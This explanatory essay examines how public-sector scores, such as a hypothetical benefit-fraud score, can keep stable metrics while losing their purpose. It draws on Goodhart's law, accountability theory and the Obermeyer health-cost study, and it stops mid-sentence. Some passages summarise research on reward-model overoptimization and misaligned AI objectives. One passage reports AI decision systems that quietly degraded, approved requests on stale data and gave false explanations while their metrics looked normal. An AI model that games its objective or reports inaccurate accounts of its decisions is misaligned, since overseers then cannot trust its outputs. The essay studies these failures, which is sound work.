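# Goodhart-style proxy failure in public-sector scoring: how a metric can stay stable while its purpose is lost

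## What a public-sector score is, and what it is meant to serve

A public-sector score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that ranks or sorts people or cases for a public decision. Benefit offices use scores to choose which claims to check, police forces use them to estimate who will reoffend, and child welfare services use them to pick out families for a visit. In each case the agency needs to know something it cannot observe when it decides, such as whether a claim is honest or a child is safe. The score is a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for an unmeasured goal. A correct guess is only part of the purpose of a public decision, because a public body also owes people reasons, answers to their questions and the correction of its mistakes.

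Goodhart's law is the common name for several related observations about what happens when people use a proxy to guide decisions. In the best-known cases, the number itself breaks down and someone notices. In a stable-metric failure, a public score stays within its normal range but no longer serves its purpose, so the failure can go unnoticed.

One of the few early counts of how far such tools had spread comes from Britain. In *The 'golden view'*, Dencik, Redden and colleagues (2019) describe sending 423 freedom-of-information requests to local authorities and their partner agencies, receiving 328 responses and identifying 53 councils that used predictive analytics. Their term "citizen scoring" covers government use of data analytics to categorise, assess and predict people, individually or as populations. The list behind the figure of 53 includes traffic software and general charting tools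 as well as products such as Risk Based Verification, which sets how much proof a benefit claimant has to show, so the figure is not a count of councils that score citizens.

### One claim, from old records to appeal

A hypothetical benefit office wants to detect fraudulent housing claims. It starts with several thousand claims that investigators examined in earlier years. Each file contains the information the office had at the time (household size, reported working hours, changes of address) and a final entry, "fraud" or "no fraud". A statistician builds the score to predict that entry, which is called the target variable. The entry shows only what investigators wrote down, which may differ from whether the claim was actually fraudulent.

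The statistician fits a model, a formula that weights the facts in each file so that the results come as close as possible to the old entries. For a new claim, the formula gives a percentage, the estimated chance that an investigation would end in a fraud finding. Managers set a threshold, such as 40%. For claims at or above it, the software recommends stopping payments while an investigator examines the claim. Below it, payments go out as usual. An official reads the recommendation and decides whether to stop payments. The investigator's conclusion enters the database as the recorded outcome, and in a year or two it will be part of the data used to fit the next version of the model. A claimant who disputes the conclusion can appeal to a tribunal.

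One of the files belongs to a cleaner whose hours change from week to week. In the archive, irregular hours often went with fraud findings, so her claim scores 40%, and the official stops her payments. The investigator finds two months in which she reported too few hours and records fraud, although she had only misread the form. She appeals, the tribunal believes her, and the office repays what it withheld. The repayment does not automatically change the fraud entry in the database, and it matters whether someone corrects it.

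### Reading the figures

Suppose the office runs a trial year in which investigators check all 1,000 claims, regardless of score. For simplicity, suppose the formula gives only three possible scores.

| Score | Files | Fraud recorded | No fraud recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| All files | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The hit rate is the share of flagged files in which investigators record fraud. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Picking files at random would give 10%, so an investigation guided by the score is four times as likely to find fraud. But the hit rate also depends on the threshold. If managers lower the threshold to 10%, the office flags 500 files and finds 80 frauds instead of 40, and the hit rate drops to 16% even though the model has not changed.

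AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud file scores higher than a randomly chosen file without fraud, with ties counting half. It does not depend on the threshold. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Each fraud file at 40% outranks 840 of the files without fraud and ties with 60, which adds 840 + 30 = 870 to the total. Each one at 10% adds 480 + 180 = 660, and each one at 4% adds 240. The total is 40 × 870 + 40 × 660 + 20 × 240 = 66,000, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUC of 0.73. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

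Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. It is exact here, since 40% of the files scored at 40% ended in a fraud finding, and the other two rows match as well. Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A formula that gave every claim 10% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to investigate, with an AUC of 0.5. Halving every score would leave the order of the files, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but files marked 20% would end in a fraud finding 40% of the time.

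Accuracy, the share of files that fall on the correct side of the threshold, is easy to misread. The score classifies 880 of the 1,000 files correctly (40 frauds and 840 others), so its accuracy is 88%. An office that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 90%, because 900 of the files are not fraudulent.

The override rate is the share of cases in which an official decides against the recommendation. If officials keep paying five of the 100 flagged claimants and stop payments to five of the other 900, the rate is 5% of flagged claims or 1% of all claims, and an agency could publish either. A low rate can mean that officials read the files and agreed with the recommendations, or that they accepted them without reading the files. And even if none of the five flagged claimants who kept their money had committed fraud, 55 others with no fraud on record went without payments during the investigation.

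Suppose ten of the 40 fraud findings among the flagged files are wrong, like the cleaner's, so the true hit rate is 30%, but nobody in the office can see this. Four of those ten people appeal, and all four win. If the office corrects its records, the recorded hit rate for the year falls to 36%. If it repays the money but doesn't correct the database, the recorded hit rate stays at 40%. AUC and calibration don't change either, because all three measures compare the score with the recorded entry.

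When the trial year ends, investigators go back to opening only the flagged files. The 60 frauds lower down go unrecorded, and the office can no longer calculate an AUC for the whole caseload. This partly explains why agencies usually report a score's accuracy on old data, the money saved and the cases closed, since running the system produces those figures anyway. If the office books £2,000 saved for every fraud finding among flagged claims, it can announce £80,000 in savings, of which £20,000 came from people who had done nothing dishonest. Agencies rarely report undiscovered wrong decisions, the reasons they gave, or the errors they corrected. Undiscovered errors are not recorded, and to count the rest, staff would have to read letters and follow files after the agency has closed them. Sometimes the public cannot find out which systems exist. A House of Commons committee recommended in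 2018 that government publish a list of algorithms in use in central and local government, and Dencik and colleagues were still waiting for one in mid-2019.

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern said

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated what became known as Goodhart's law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown was most severe for the measures the banks had chosen. This led him to say that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside based on some limited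 observation, and did not claim a theory behind it. He later explained that people under a target change their behaviour to meet it, and that the authorities, who want to show that they have met their targets, may hold back when they notice others manipulating the result.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the idea to scoring. It models a statistician who fits a formula to honest historical data and then publishes it to people who can alter their own data at a cost. In the simplest version, an item in the formula has weight β, and changing that item by an amount a costs a person ca²/2, where a higher c makes faking more costly. The change raises the person's score by βa, so the best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. People therefore fake more when the weight is heavier. Since everybody's score rises by the same amount, the statistician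 can subtract it, and the predictions become as good as they were on honest data. People still bear the cost of manipulating their data, though they no longer gain from it, and the prediction error does not reveal this.

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators. The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called his evidence mostly anecdotal. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed, and these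 confessions raised the clearance rate. In another example, an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in work, so staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Her example was the upper-second degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them. She took the link to Goodhart from Keith Hoskin, who had written on accountability the year before. Hood and Piotrowska also note this in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*.

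People often quote Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell as stating one law, but they describe different damage. In Goodhart's version, a statistical regularity collapses, and an economist with the data can observe the collapse. In Strathern's, a grade no longer distinguishes better performance from worse. Campbell's second law concerns harm to the work itself, which can continue while the indicator looks healthy. It fits public scores most closely. Hood and Piotrowska explain why a series may show no break. If officials have an incentive to misreport from the day a spending category begins, the figures are likely to be contaminated from the start, so there is no accurate earlier period to compare them with. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later divided the mechanisms into four variants.

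### Answering for a decision

Much of what the invented office failed to measure comes under accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines this as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday use of the word, which covers anything from openness to good behaviour, and one can check whether a case meets it. The forum might be a court, an ombudsman, an auditor or a parliament. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only providing information. Consequences need not be formal penalties, and they need not follow every time.

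On this definition, an office that published its formula, its threshold and its AUC would be transparent but not accountable. The cleaner needs someone who can ask the office why irregular hours count against her, decide whether the answer is good enough, and make the office act if it is not. She also needs to know whom to ask. A contractor may have written the formula, a manager chosen the threshold, an official stopped the payments and an investigator made the entry. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One response is to hold the organisation itself answerable, so a tribunal can judge the result without first working out which person caused it.

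Accountability is part of what a public-sector score is meant to serve, as well as a way of getting more decisions right. Bovens finds three main reasons for accountability in the literature: it lets citizens control those who hold office, it checks the abuse of power, and it makes agencies learn from their mistakes. Only the last is chiefly about performance. Citizens would want the other two even from an agency that seldom erred, because if nobody could question the agency, they would have to take its good record on trust.

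The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in Osborn v Parole Board (2013), a case about prisoners who wanted an oral hearing. Lord Reed, who gave the court's judgment, accepted that fair procedure tends to produce better decisions because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it. But he held that it also serves two other purposes. One, explained in Administrative Law Matters' *The Basis of Fairness in Administrative Law*, is to respect the dignity of the person concerned, who is likely to feel a sense of injustice without a say in the decision. The other, noted in UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, is to uphold the rule of law.

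That is a statement of law, and it leaves the philosophical question open. The opposing view is that citizens are best served by correct outcomes, however an agency reaches them. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq comes close to this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines four possible grounds for a right to have a human decide: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, state action that is poorly reasoned or not individual enough, and harm to third parties. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, and that people should instead have an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) makes the practical argument that, unless machine errors are harder to remedy than human ones, there is no reason to prefer human errors, and the sensible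 aim is better machines.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* points out that appeals can also raise the net error rate, for example if mainly wealthy parents challenge their children's correctly low grades and flawed human reviewers raise some of them. The same could happen in the benefit office. Four wrongly accused claimants appealed and won, which cut the number of wrong findings from ten to six. If six real fraudsters with good lawyers had also won, there would have been twelve wrong outcomes. The essay proposes reviewing the performance of the whole tool as well as single cases.

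This is a good argument against relying on appeals alone, but a weaker one for relying on calibration. The invented score was perfectly calibrated to the office's own records, yet a quarter of the fraud findings among flagged claims were wrong. A review of the whole tool would expose those errors only if the reviewers had other evidence, and what claimants say in their own defence is an obvious source. So someone who cares only about outcomes still has reason to want claimants heard. The harder disagreement is over whether a claimant who did commit fraud can complain that the office stopped his payments without ever telling him why. He can on Lord Reed's reasoning, but not if only outcomes matter.

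## How a proxy comes apart from its goal while the number holds steady

An office's hit rate and AUC don't measure whether it hears claimants and gives them reasons, so it can do less of this work without either figure changing. Manheim and Garrabrant's model makes it easier to see when this happens, because it treats the goal and the metric as separate quantities. In the model, a regulator (whoever is in charge) faces a set of possible states s. The regulator cannot observe a state's true value G(s), which is the goal, but can observe its metric M(s). The regulator sets a cut-off c and admits only the states where M(s) ≥ c. In a public agency the states are usually cases, and admitting one may mean visiting a family or investigating a claim. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between M and G under this kind of selection pressure.

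### Four ways for a metric and a goal to separate

Measurement error alone produces the regressional variant, in which M = G + X and X is normally distributed noise. Suppose a council ranks households by a questionnaire score M to decide which 1% to visit, and G is how badly each household needs the visit. G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The top 1% of any normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen households average 3.8 on M. G and X contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average each supplies half of that 3.8, and the chosen households average only 1.9 on need. If the council could observe need directly and visit the neediest 1%, those households would average 2.67.

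*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for a given M, the expected G exceeds its mean by the excess of M over its own mean, multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). Here that fraction is one half. A better questionnaire with a quarter of the noise variance would raise it to four fifths. A council that takes 3.8 as a measure of need will overestimate need, but the households at the top of its list are still the best ones to visit.

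The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those used to learn the relationship between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In one, the model is too simple, and an error that was negligible in the usual range grows outside it. In the other, a different process takes over beyond some point a, so the goal G equals the metric M plus x up to a, and M plus y above it. Suppose almost everyone in the benefit office's archive had moved home at most three times in a year, and the fraud formula adds five percentage points per move. A claimant with nine moves gets 45 extra points. But people who move nine times in a year may be sleeping in hostels or hiding from a violent partner, so their records are produced by a different process. With a = 40, x = 0 and y = −30, a claim scored at 35% carries a risk of 35%, while one scored at 45% carries a risk of 15%.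 If the office investigates only claims scored above 40%, it selects only claims whose risk the formula overstates.

Regressional and extremal effects come from selecting among existing cases, whereas a causal effect comes from intervening to change M. Suppose well-staffed offices decide claims both faster and more correctly, so that speed is M = X + e₁ and correctness is G = X + e₂, where X is staffing and the e terms are chance. Speed then predicts correctness, but if a ministry orders every office to decide within ten days, it changes M without changing X, so correctness does not improve. If the ministry instead brought every office up to full staffing, both speed and correctness would improve, but the remaining differences in speed would be chance and would no longer indicate which offices decide well. An agency can also break the causal chain between the goal and the metric. Wrong decisions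 lead to appeals, and appeals lead to overturned decisions, so if the agency makes appealing harder, fewer decisions are overturned even if just as many are wrong.

In the adversarial variant, another party with different aims causes the failure. This can happen even if the regulator offers no reward. For example, if an agency immediately pays claims scored as low-risk, a fraud ring can find the kinds of application whose risk the score underestimates and submit those, so that a disproportionate share of the claims that pass are the ring's. More often, the regulator creates the incentive by adding its metric M to what the other party already wants. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as G_A + M_R, the agent's own goal plus the regulator's metric.

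Britain's ambulance service is a standard example. In *Performance, not theatre*, Schuster describes how, from 2002, regional ambulance trusts received star ratings based partly on how quickly they reached patients. Trusts that failed faced public shaming, while those that did well won praise and more autonomy. The share of patients reached within the time limit rose. Some of the rise came from staff falsifying response times by hand. Trusts also stationed ambulances near patients they could reach in time, which got help to some people sooner but left others waiting much longer. Schuster concludes that the service produced no more value for citizens, though he doesn't quantify how much of the gain came from either practice.

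Governments can keep a public spending figure on target by changing what it counts. A 2015 law commits Britain to spending 0.7% of gross national income on overseas aid, and NATO's guideline for defence is 2% of GDP. Hood and Piotrowska show how governments met such commitments partly in this way. In 2017 the aid minister told Parliament that more than £100 million of government spending would be classified as development assistance, which let the government claim the 0.7% without raising the aid department's budget in line with national income. The government also added war pensions, contributions to UN peacekeeping and the pensions of retired civilian staff to the defence total it reported to NATO for 2015, as NATO's rules allowed. The Treasury calls loading extra duties onto a budget a "tuck-under". In 2011, for instance, the BBC World Service moved from the Foreign Office's unprotected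 budget to the protected aid budget, which remained nominally intact but had more to pay for.

Under the Private Finance Initiative, contractors borrowed the money to build schools and hospitals, and the government paid them back over 25 to 30 years. Annual investment under the initiative peaked at £8.6 billion in 2007/08, and in 2016–17 up to £33 billion of the resulting liabilities were still outside the national accounts measure of debt. The initiative's growth does not prove that anyone was hiding debt, because the government also had a legitimate reason to use it: ordinary public building projects tended to run late and over budget. The motive is clearer at the Ministry of Defence, which in 2003 planned to turn £1 billion a year of non-cash costs, such as depreciation, into money it could spend. Treasury analysts attributed 35% of that to accounting changes contrived to show savings.

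Economists have a standard check for this kind of manipulation, which compares the yearly change in government debt with the yearly deficit. A persistent gap suggests hidden spending. Britain's gap averaged close to zero over fifteen years, but the check could not detect the private finance deals because their liabilities entered neither the debt nor the deficit. This weakened accountability, since Parliament needs figures that mean the same thing from year to year to judge whether the government kept a spending promise.

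### What happens as pressure on the number grows

Goodhart's law is usually pictured as a proxy that keeps rising while the goal rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues gave an early measured example with language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers train such models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one that a small model rated highest. As the number of answers grew, the small model's rating of the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's rating rose and then fell. The large model's rating followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection had moved the answers from the language model's usual ones.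 The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Normally distributed noise cannot produce this shape, because under the regressional rule a higher M always means a higher expected G.

Whether the goal falls depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write M = G + ξ, where ξ is a discrepancy independent of G. When ξ is normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top cases approaches zero very slowly as that group narrows. In the council's example, the correlation is 0.71 across all households and about 0.30 within the top 1%, even though need keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this form benign. An evaluator who looked only at the visited households would find a low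 correlation and might wrongly conclude that the score had failed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected G rises with the cut-off up to a certain point and then stays level. They call the law strong when further selection does harm, which can happen when the errors follow a power law, a distribution in which huge values are much more common. A case with a low G needs a larger error to pass the cut-off, and under a power law a larger error tends to overshoot it by more. So among the cases that pass, the highest values of M tend to belong to the lowest values of G. In the extreme, the selected cases are no better than a random draw.

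Their rule of thumb for errors of this kind is that a regulator should not select fewer than the top 49% of cases when the correlation between M and G is 0.9, or fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Many public scores don't have such errors, however. If both the score and the true risk lie between 0 and 100%, the error can never exceed 100 points, so it has no long tail. The strong form is a greater worry where an agency ranks cases by a quantity with no fixed upper limit, such as the pounds it expects to lose.

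Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, the outcome is still benign. In another of their examples, large errors tend to occur where G is small, and G falls towards zero as M rises. It falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. Agencies rarely know how their own errors are distributed or how they depend on the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and an agency that cannot observe G is in much the same position.

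### When the number does not move

All of these results describe how G changes when someone pushes M up and the relationship between the two stays fixed. When M is flat, nobody is selecting any harder. Since M = G + ξ, if G falls while M stays the same, ξ has grown by the same amount.

A proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explains why M can miss the fall. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot go. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles, every attribute left out of its objective ends up at its floor. Suppose one omitted attribute, k, were still above its floor. The robot could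 lower k a little without changing the objective, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would rise, so the optimisation had not settled.

The metric stays flat if the proof stops halfway. Suppose k is lowered and the freed resources are spent on something else that M leaves out, or returned to the treasury. G falls but M does not change, because a small change in M is the sum of (∂M/∂sⱼ)Δsⱼ over the attributes sⱼ that M depends on, and this sum has no term for k. M therefore stays flat when it does not depend on the part of G that is falling and the parts it does depend on do not change. It will change only if the loss of k eventually damages one of those parts.

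In the benefit office, k can be the minutes an official spends on each file. Suppose the official works eight hours a day and managers double the daily quota from 40 files to 80, which cuts k from twelve minutes to six. This affects neither the score, which the software calculates before the official opens the file, nor the outcome, which an investigator enters afterwards. In a year under each quota, investigators check the same kind of caseload, 1,000 claims with 100 flagged, and record no fraud for 60 of the flagged claimants. Suppose that with twelve minutes the official has time to read the claimant's letter and payslips, recognises 20 of those 60 as probably honest and keeps paying them. With six minutes the official recognises only five.

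| | 40 files a day | 80 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per file | 12 | 6 |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Hit rate among flagged claims | 40% | 40% |
| Claimants without recorded fraud who keep their payments, out of 60 flagged | 20 | 5 |

Fifteen more people lose their income during an investigation that finds nothing, although the score is as accurate as before. The office could calculate the last row by matching payments to investigators' findings, but its routine doesn't require this. It will report that each official now decides twice as many claims. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the office's objective includes the number of files but not the minutes spent on each. In practice, the accuracy figures might even improve if hurried investigators begin to record what the score predicted.

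The office is not necessarily worse off on balance. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, optimising an incomplete objective eventually does unlimited harm, but the theorem requires a technical condition and at least one left-out attribute that can fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that a floor can prevent the harm. In his example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, total value is x + y, and the feasible states satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with neither quantity below zero. Maximising x alone leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, which lowers total value from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3) but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the starting point is (2, 2). Neth also objects that the theorem's technical condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

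He replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance: some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than they were, but the condition does not determine how soon that happens. Whether it holds for the benefit office is a question of fact. If officials given twelve minutes almost never changed a decision, halving the time makes decisions only slightly less accurate, and processing the extra 40 files may get other people their money weeks earlier. If the office found its mistakes during those twelve minutes, perhaps no number of extra files would make up for the lost time.

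In these terms, a stable-metric failure is a drop in G while M stays within its normal range. The ambulance targets don't meet this definition because the reported figure rose. The aid target does, though it failed in a slightly different way from the quota. Ordinary aid spending did count toward the 0.7%, but reclassified items made up the part that a growing aid budget would otherwise have supplied. In scoring, stable-metric failure usually happens because the score never measured part of its purpose.

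### Indicators that run down

Public management researchers described something close to this before scoring software was common. Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta named it the performance paradox. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government defines it as a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance, and the usual explanation is that indicators become worse measures of performance as they are used. In *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) argue that public bodies are especially prone to it, partly because their costs and revenues are separate. Unlike a shop, a benefit office can serve people badly without losing income. They argue that the paradox can arise by accident or by design, and that governments should use several indicators and balance the amount of "measure pressure" they apply.

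A weak correlation is an uncertain sign of trouble, though. If 50 offices all learn to answer letters within a week, their figures bunch together and no longer separate good offices from mediocre ones, even if all 50 have improved. Strathern's upper-second degree lost its meaning in a similar way. A correlation can also stay strong while G falls. Suppose M and G agree perfectly across the 50 offices, and then every office cuts its scrutiny so that G drops by two points everywhere while M stays the same. The correlation is still perfect, so a researcher who measured G but reported only the correlation would find nothing wrong.

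Software engineers have recently reported the same pattern in working systems. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) lists seven kinds of failure in AI systems that make chains of decisions, drawn from services that handle around a billion events a day. By Pandey's count, standard measures miss four of them entirely and catch the other three only after a delay. One service had 100 to 150 milliseconds for each decision. When its data sources slowed down, it skipped some of the information and switched to a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed within limits while the decisions got worse, much as they did for the official with 80 files. In another case, an upstream service kept timing out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. It approved some requests that it should have refused, and the logs showed no failures.

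The case closest to public decisions involved a system that scored access requests for risk. It flagged the right requests, but the software that explained its decisions attributed them to geography. When engineers changed the geography, the predictions hardly moved, so the explanation was wrong. Measuring accuracy could not reveal this error because the decisions were correct. A claimant given such an explanation would spend an appeal contesting a fact that had made no difference. Pandey is a single independent researcher reporting his own observations of systems he does not name, and not all seven of his kinds of failure involve a stable metric. In one, clicks on a ranking system rose while users' long-term satisfaction gradually fell. His list shows that such failures occur, but not how often.

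### Whether a flat metric is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post about the earlier version of the scheme, objects that one of the four variants, the regressional, has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. The post argues that everyone already knew an imperfect measure picks imperfectly, and that such a measure is no worse at the top of the range than anywhere else. The council's questionnaire supports this, since each extra point of score means half an extra point of need throughout the range. The post suggests keeping Goodhart's name for failures beyond this unavoidable error. That seems right for public scoring, where an agency that mistakes ordinary noise for corruption of the measure may throw away a useful tool.

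The post also argues that the adversarial variant is too broad, and proposes dividing it by how the incentive goes wrong. The reward may be greatest for something nobody wanted, or it may misdirect people only near a boundary, such as an income at which the tax rate jumps. Or it may be easier to corrupt the information than to do the work. Manheim replied that the paper had already described this variant as less clear than the others. He added that, in his later analysis, failures among several parties are the same kinds as single-party failures, but caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. The finer division is useful to auditors. Checking the logs against an independent clock would expose an altered response time, but would not reveal that someone had parked an ambulance in the wrong place.

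A metric can stay flat, and even stay perfectly correlated with its goal, while its relationship to the goal collapses, because that relationship includes the levels of both quantities. Goodhart spoke of a regularity that collapses, and Manheim and Garrabrant define their effect by a collapse in the relationship between M and G. One could object that nothing collapsed in the example of the 50 offices, since the correlation stayed perfect. But if an M of 5 used to go with a G of 5 and now goes with a G of 3, anyone who infers G from M is wrong by two points every time. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's sub-cases also covers this possibility. In it, the goal has several causes and the metric reflects only some of them, so G is normally distributed around X + M, where X is the cause missing from the metric. In the quota example, X falls after the office has begun to rely on M.

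The rest of the objection concerns the cause. Goodhart's law describes the effects of putting pressure on a metric, but a metric can also miss a loss that it did not cause. If managers doubled the quota because headquarters judged them on files closed, or because they took a good AUC to mean that the files hardly needed reading, then reliance on the numbers caused the loss of scrutiny, and Campbell's warning about damage to the work itself applies. If the treasury halved the staff and would have done so regardless of the score, the score merely failed to measure what was lost. One way to distinguish these cases is to look at comparable offices that had the same budget but never used the score. A claimant whose letter went unread is equally badly off in both cases, but in the second, abolishing the score would not restore any of the six minutes.

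## What the score is built to match

A score can also miss its purpose from its first day in use, without anyone falsifying a number, because of choices its designers made. One is the choice of target variable, which agencies usually take from their own records. These records cost little to reuse, but they mostly show what the agency itself did, spent or concluded. Designers may also adjust the formula until it puts a preset share of people in each category.

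### Health costs in place of health needs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to score the patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one widely used commercial tool at a large academic hospital. Government agencies have developed similar tools.

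The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, the tool used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health in the year of the prediction, using diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings.

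At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the two groups' costs were almost the same. At the median score, costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked whether the tool was calibrated to cost for each group would have found little wrong.

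Both findings hold because the hospital spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest possible causes, including transport, work and child care demands, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data cannot separate the effects of each. The tool correctly predicted that the health system would spend less on these patients, and the hospital took that to mean they needed less care.

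To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

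| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these targets is defensible, and the models don't differ dramatically in how well they predict. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A hospital that judged the three models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first.

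Human review did little to correct for the choice of target. Doctors saw the scores along with other information about their patients, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Randomly selecting patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the two figures. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

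The number of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it depends on diagnosis, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If that is more common among Black patients, the true gap is wider than the study found. Need is also a proxy for benefit. The programme is meant for the patients who will benefit most, and hospitals assume these are the sickest, but some very sick people may gain little from an extra nurse.

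### Testing a score against its own records

Suppose G is the care a patient needs, measured in dollars, and Y is the care the hospital records. Then Y = G − w, where w is the care the patient needed but did not get. With enough data, a good model approaches E[Y | x], the average recorded cost for patients with file data x, which equals E[G | x] − E[w | x]. If w is unrelated to anything in the file, the second term is the same for everyone, and the patients stay in the right order. If w is larger for people from certain neighbourhoods or with certain patterns of claims, the model ranks them lower than others with the same expected need, and more data makes it reproduce that gap more precisely.

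Developers usually test a model on files they held back during training. This guards against a formula that has memorised its examples, but these files also contain Y. Accuracy, AUC and calibration all compare the score with Y, so none of them uses G. Two hospitals with the same scores and costs would report the same results, even if one treated everyone according to need and the other turned people away.

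The test can even favour the worse score. When tested against cost, a model that predicted need perfectly would have an error of w for every patient, while a model that predicted cost perfectly would have no error. A developer who chose between them by test results would discard the model that predicts need, which is the one the programme should use.

This error consistently places some people too low on the list, unlike the random noise in the council's questionnaire. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect it only because the hospital had a second measure of the goal, based on blood tests and diagnoses, that did not depend on spending.

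### Rearrests and fraud findings

Courts and police forces want to know who will commit another crime, but they have records only of people who are caught. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing as a parallel case, because measured crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. The chance that a released person is arrested again is rd + (1 − r)f, where r is the chance that the person reoffends, d is the chance that police arrest someone who reoffends, and f is the chance that they arrest someone who does not.

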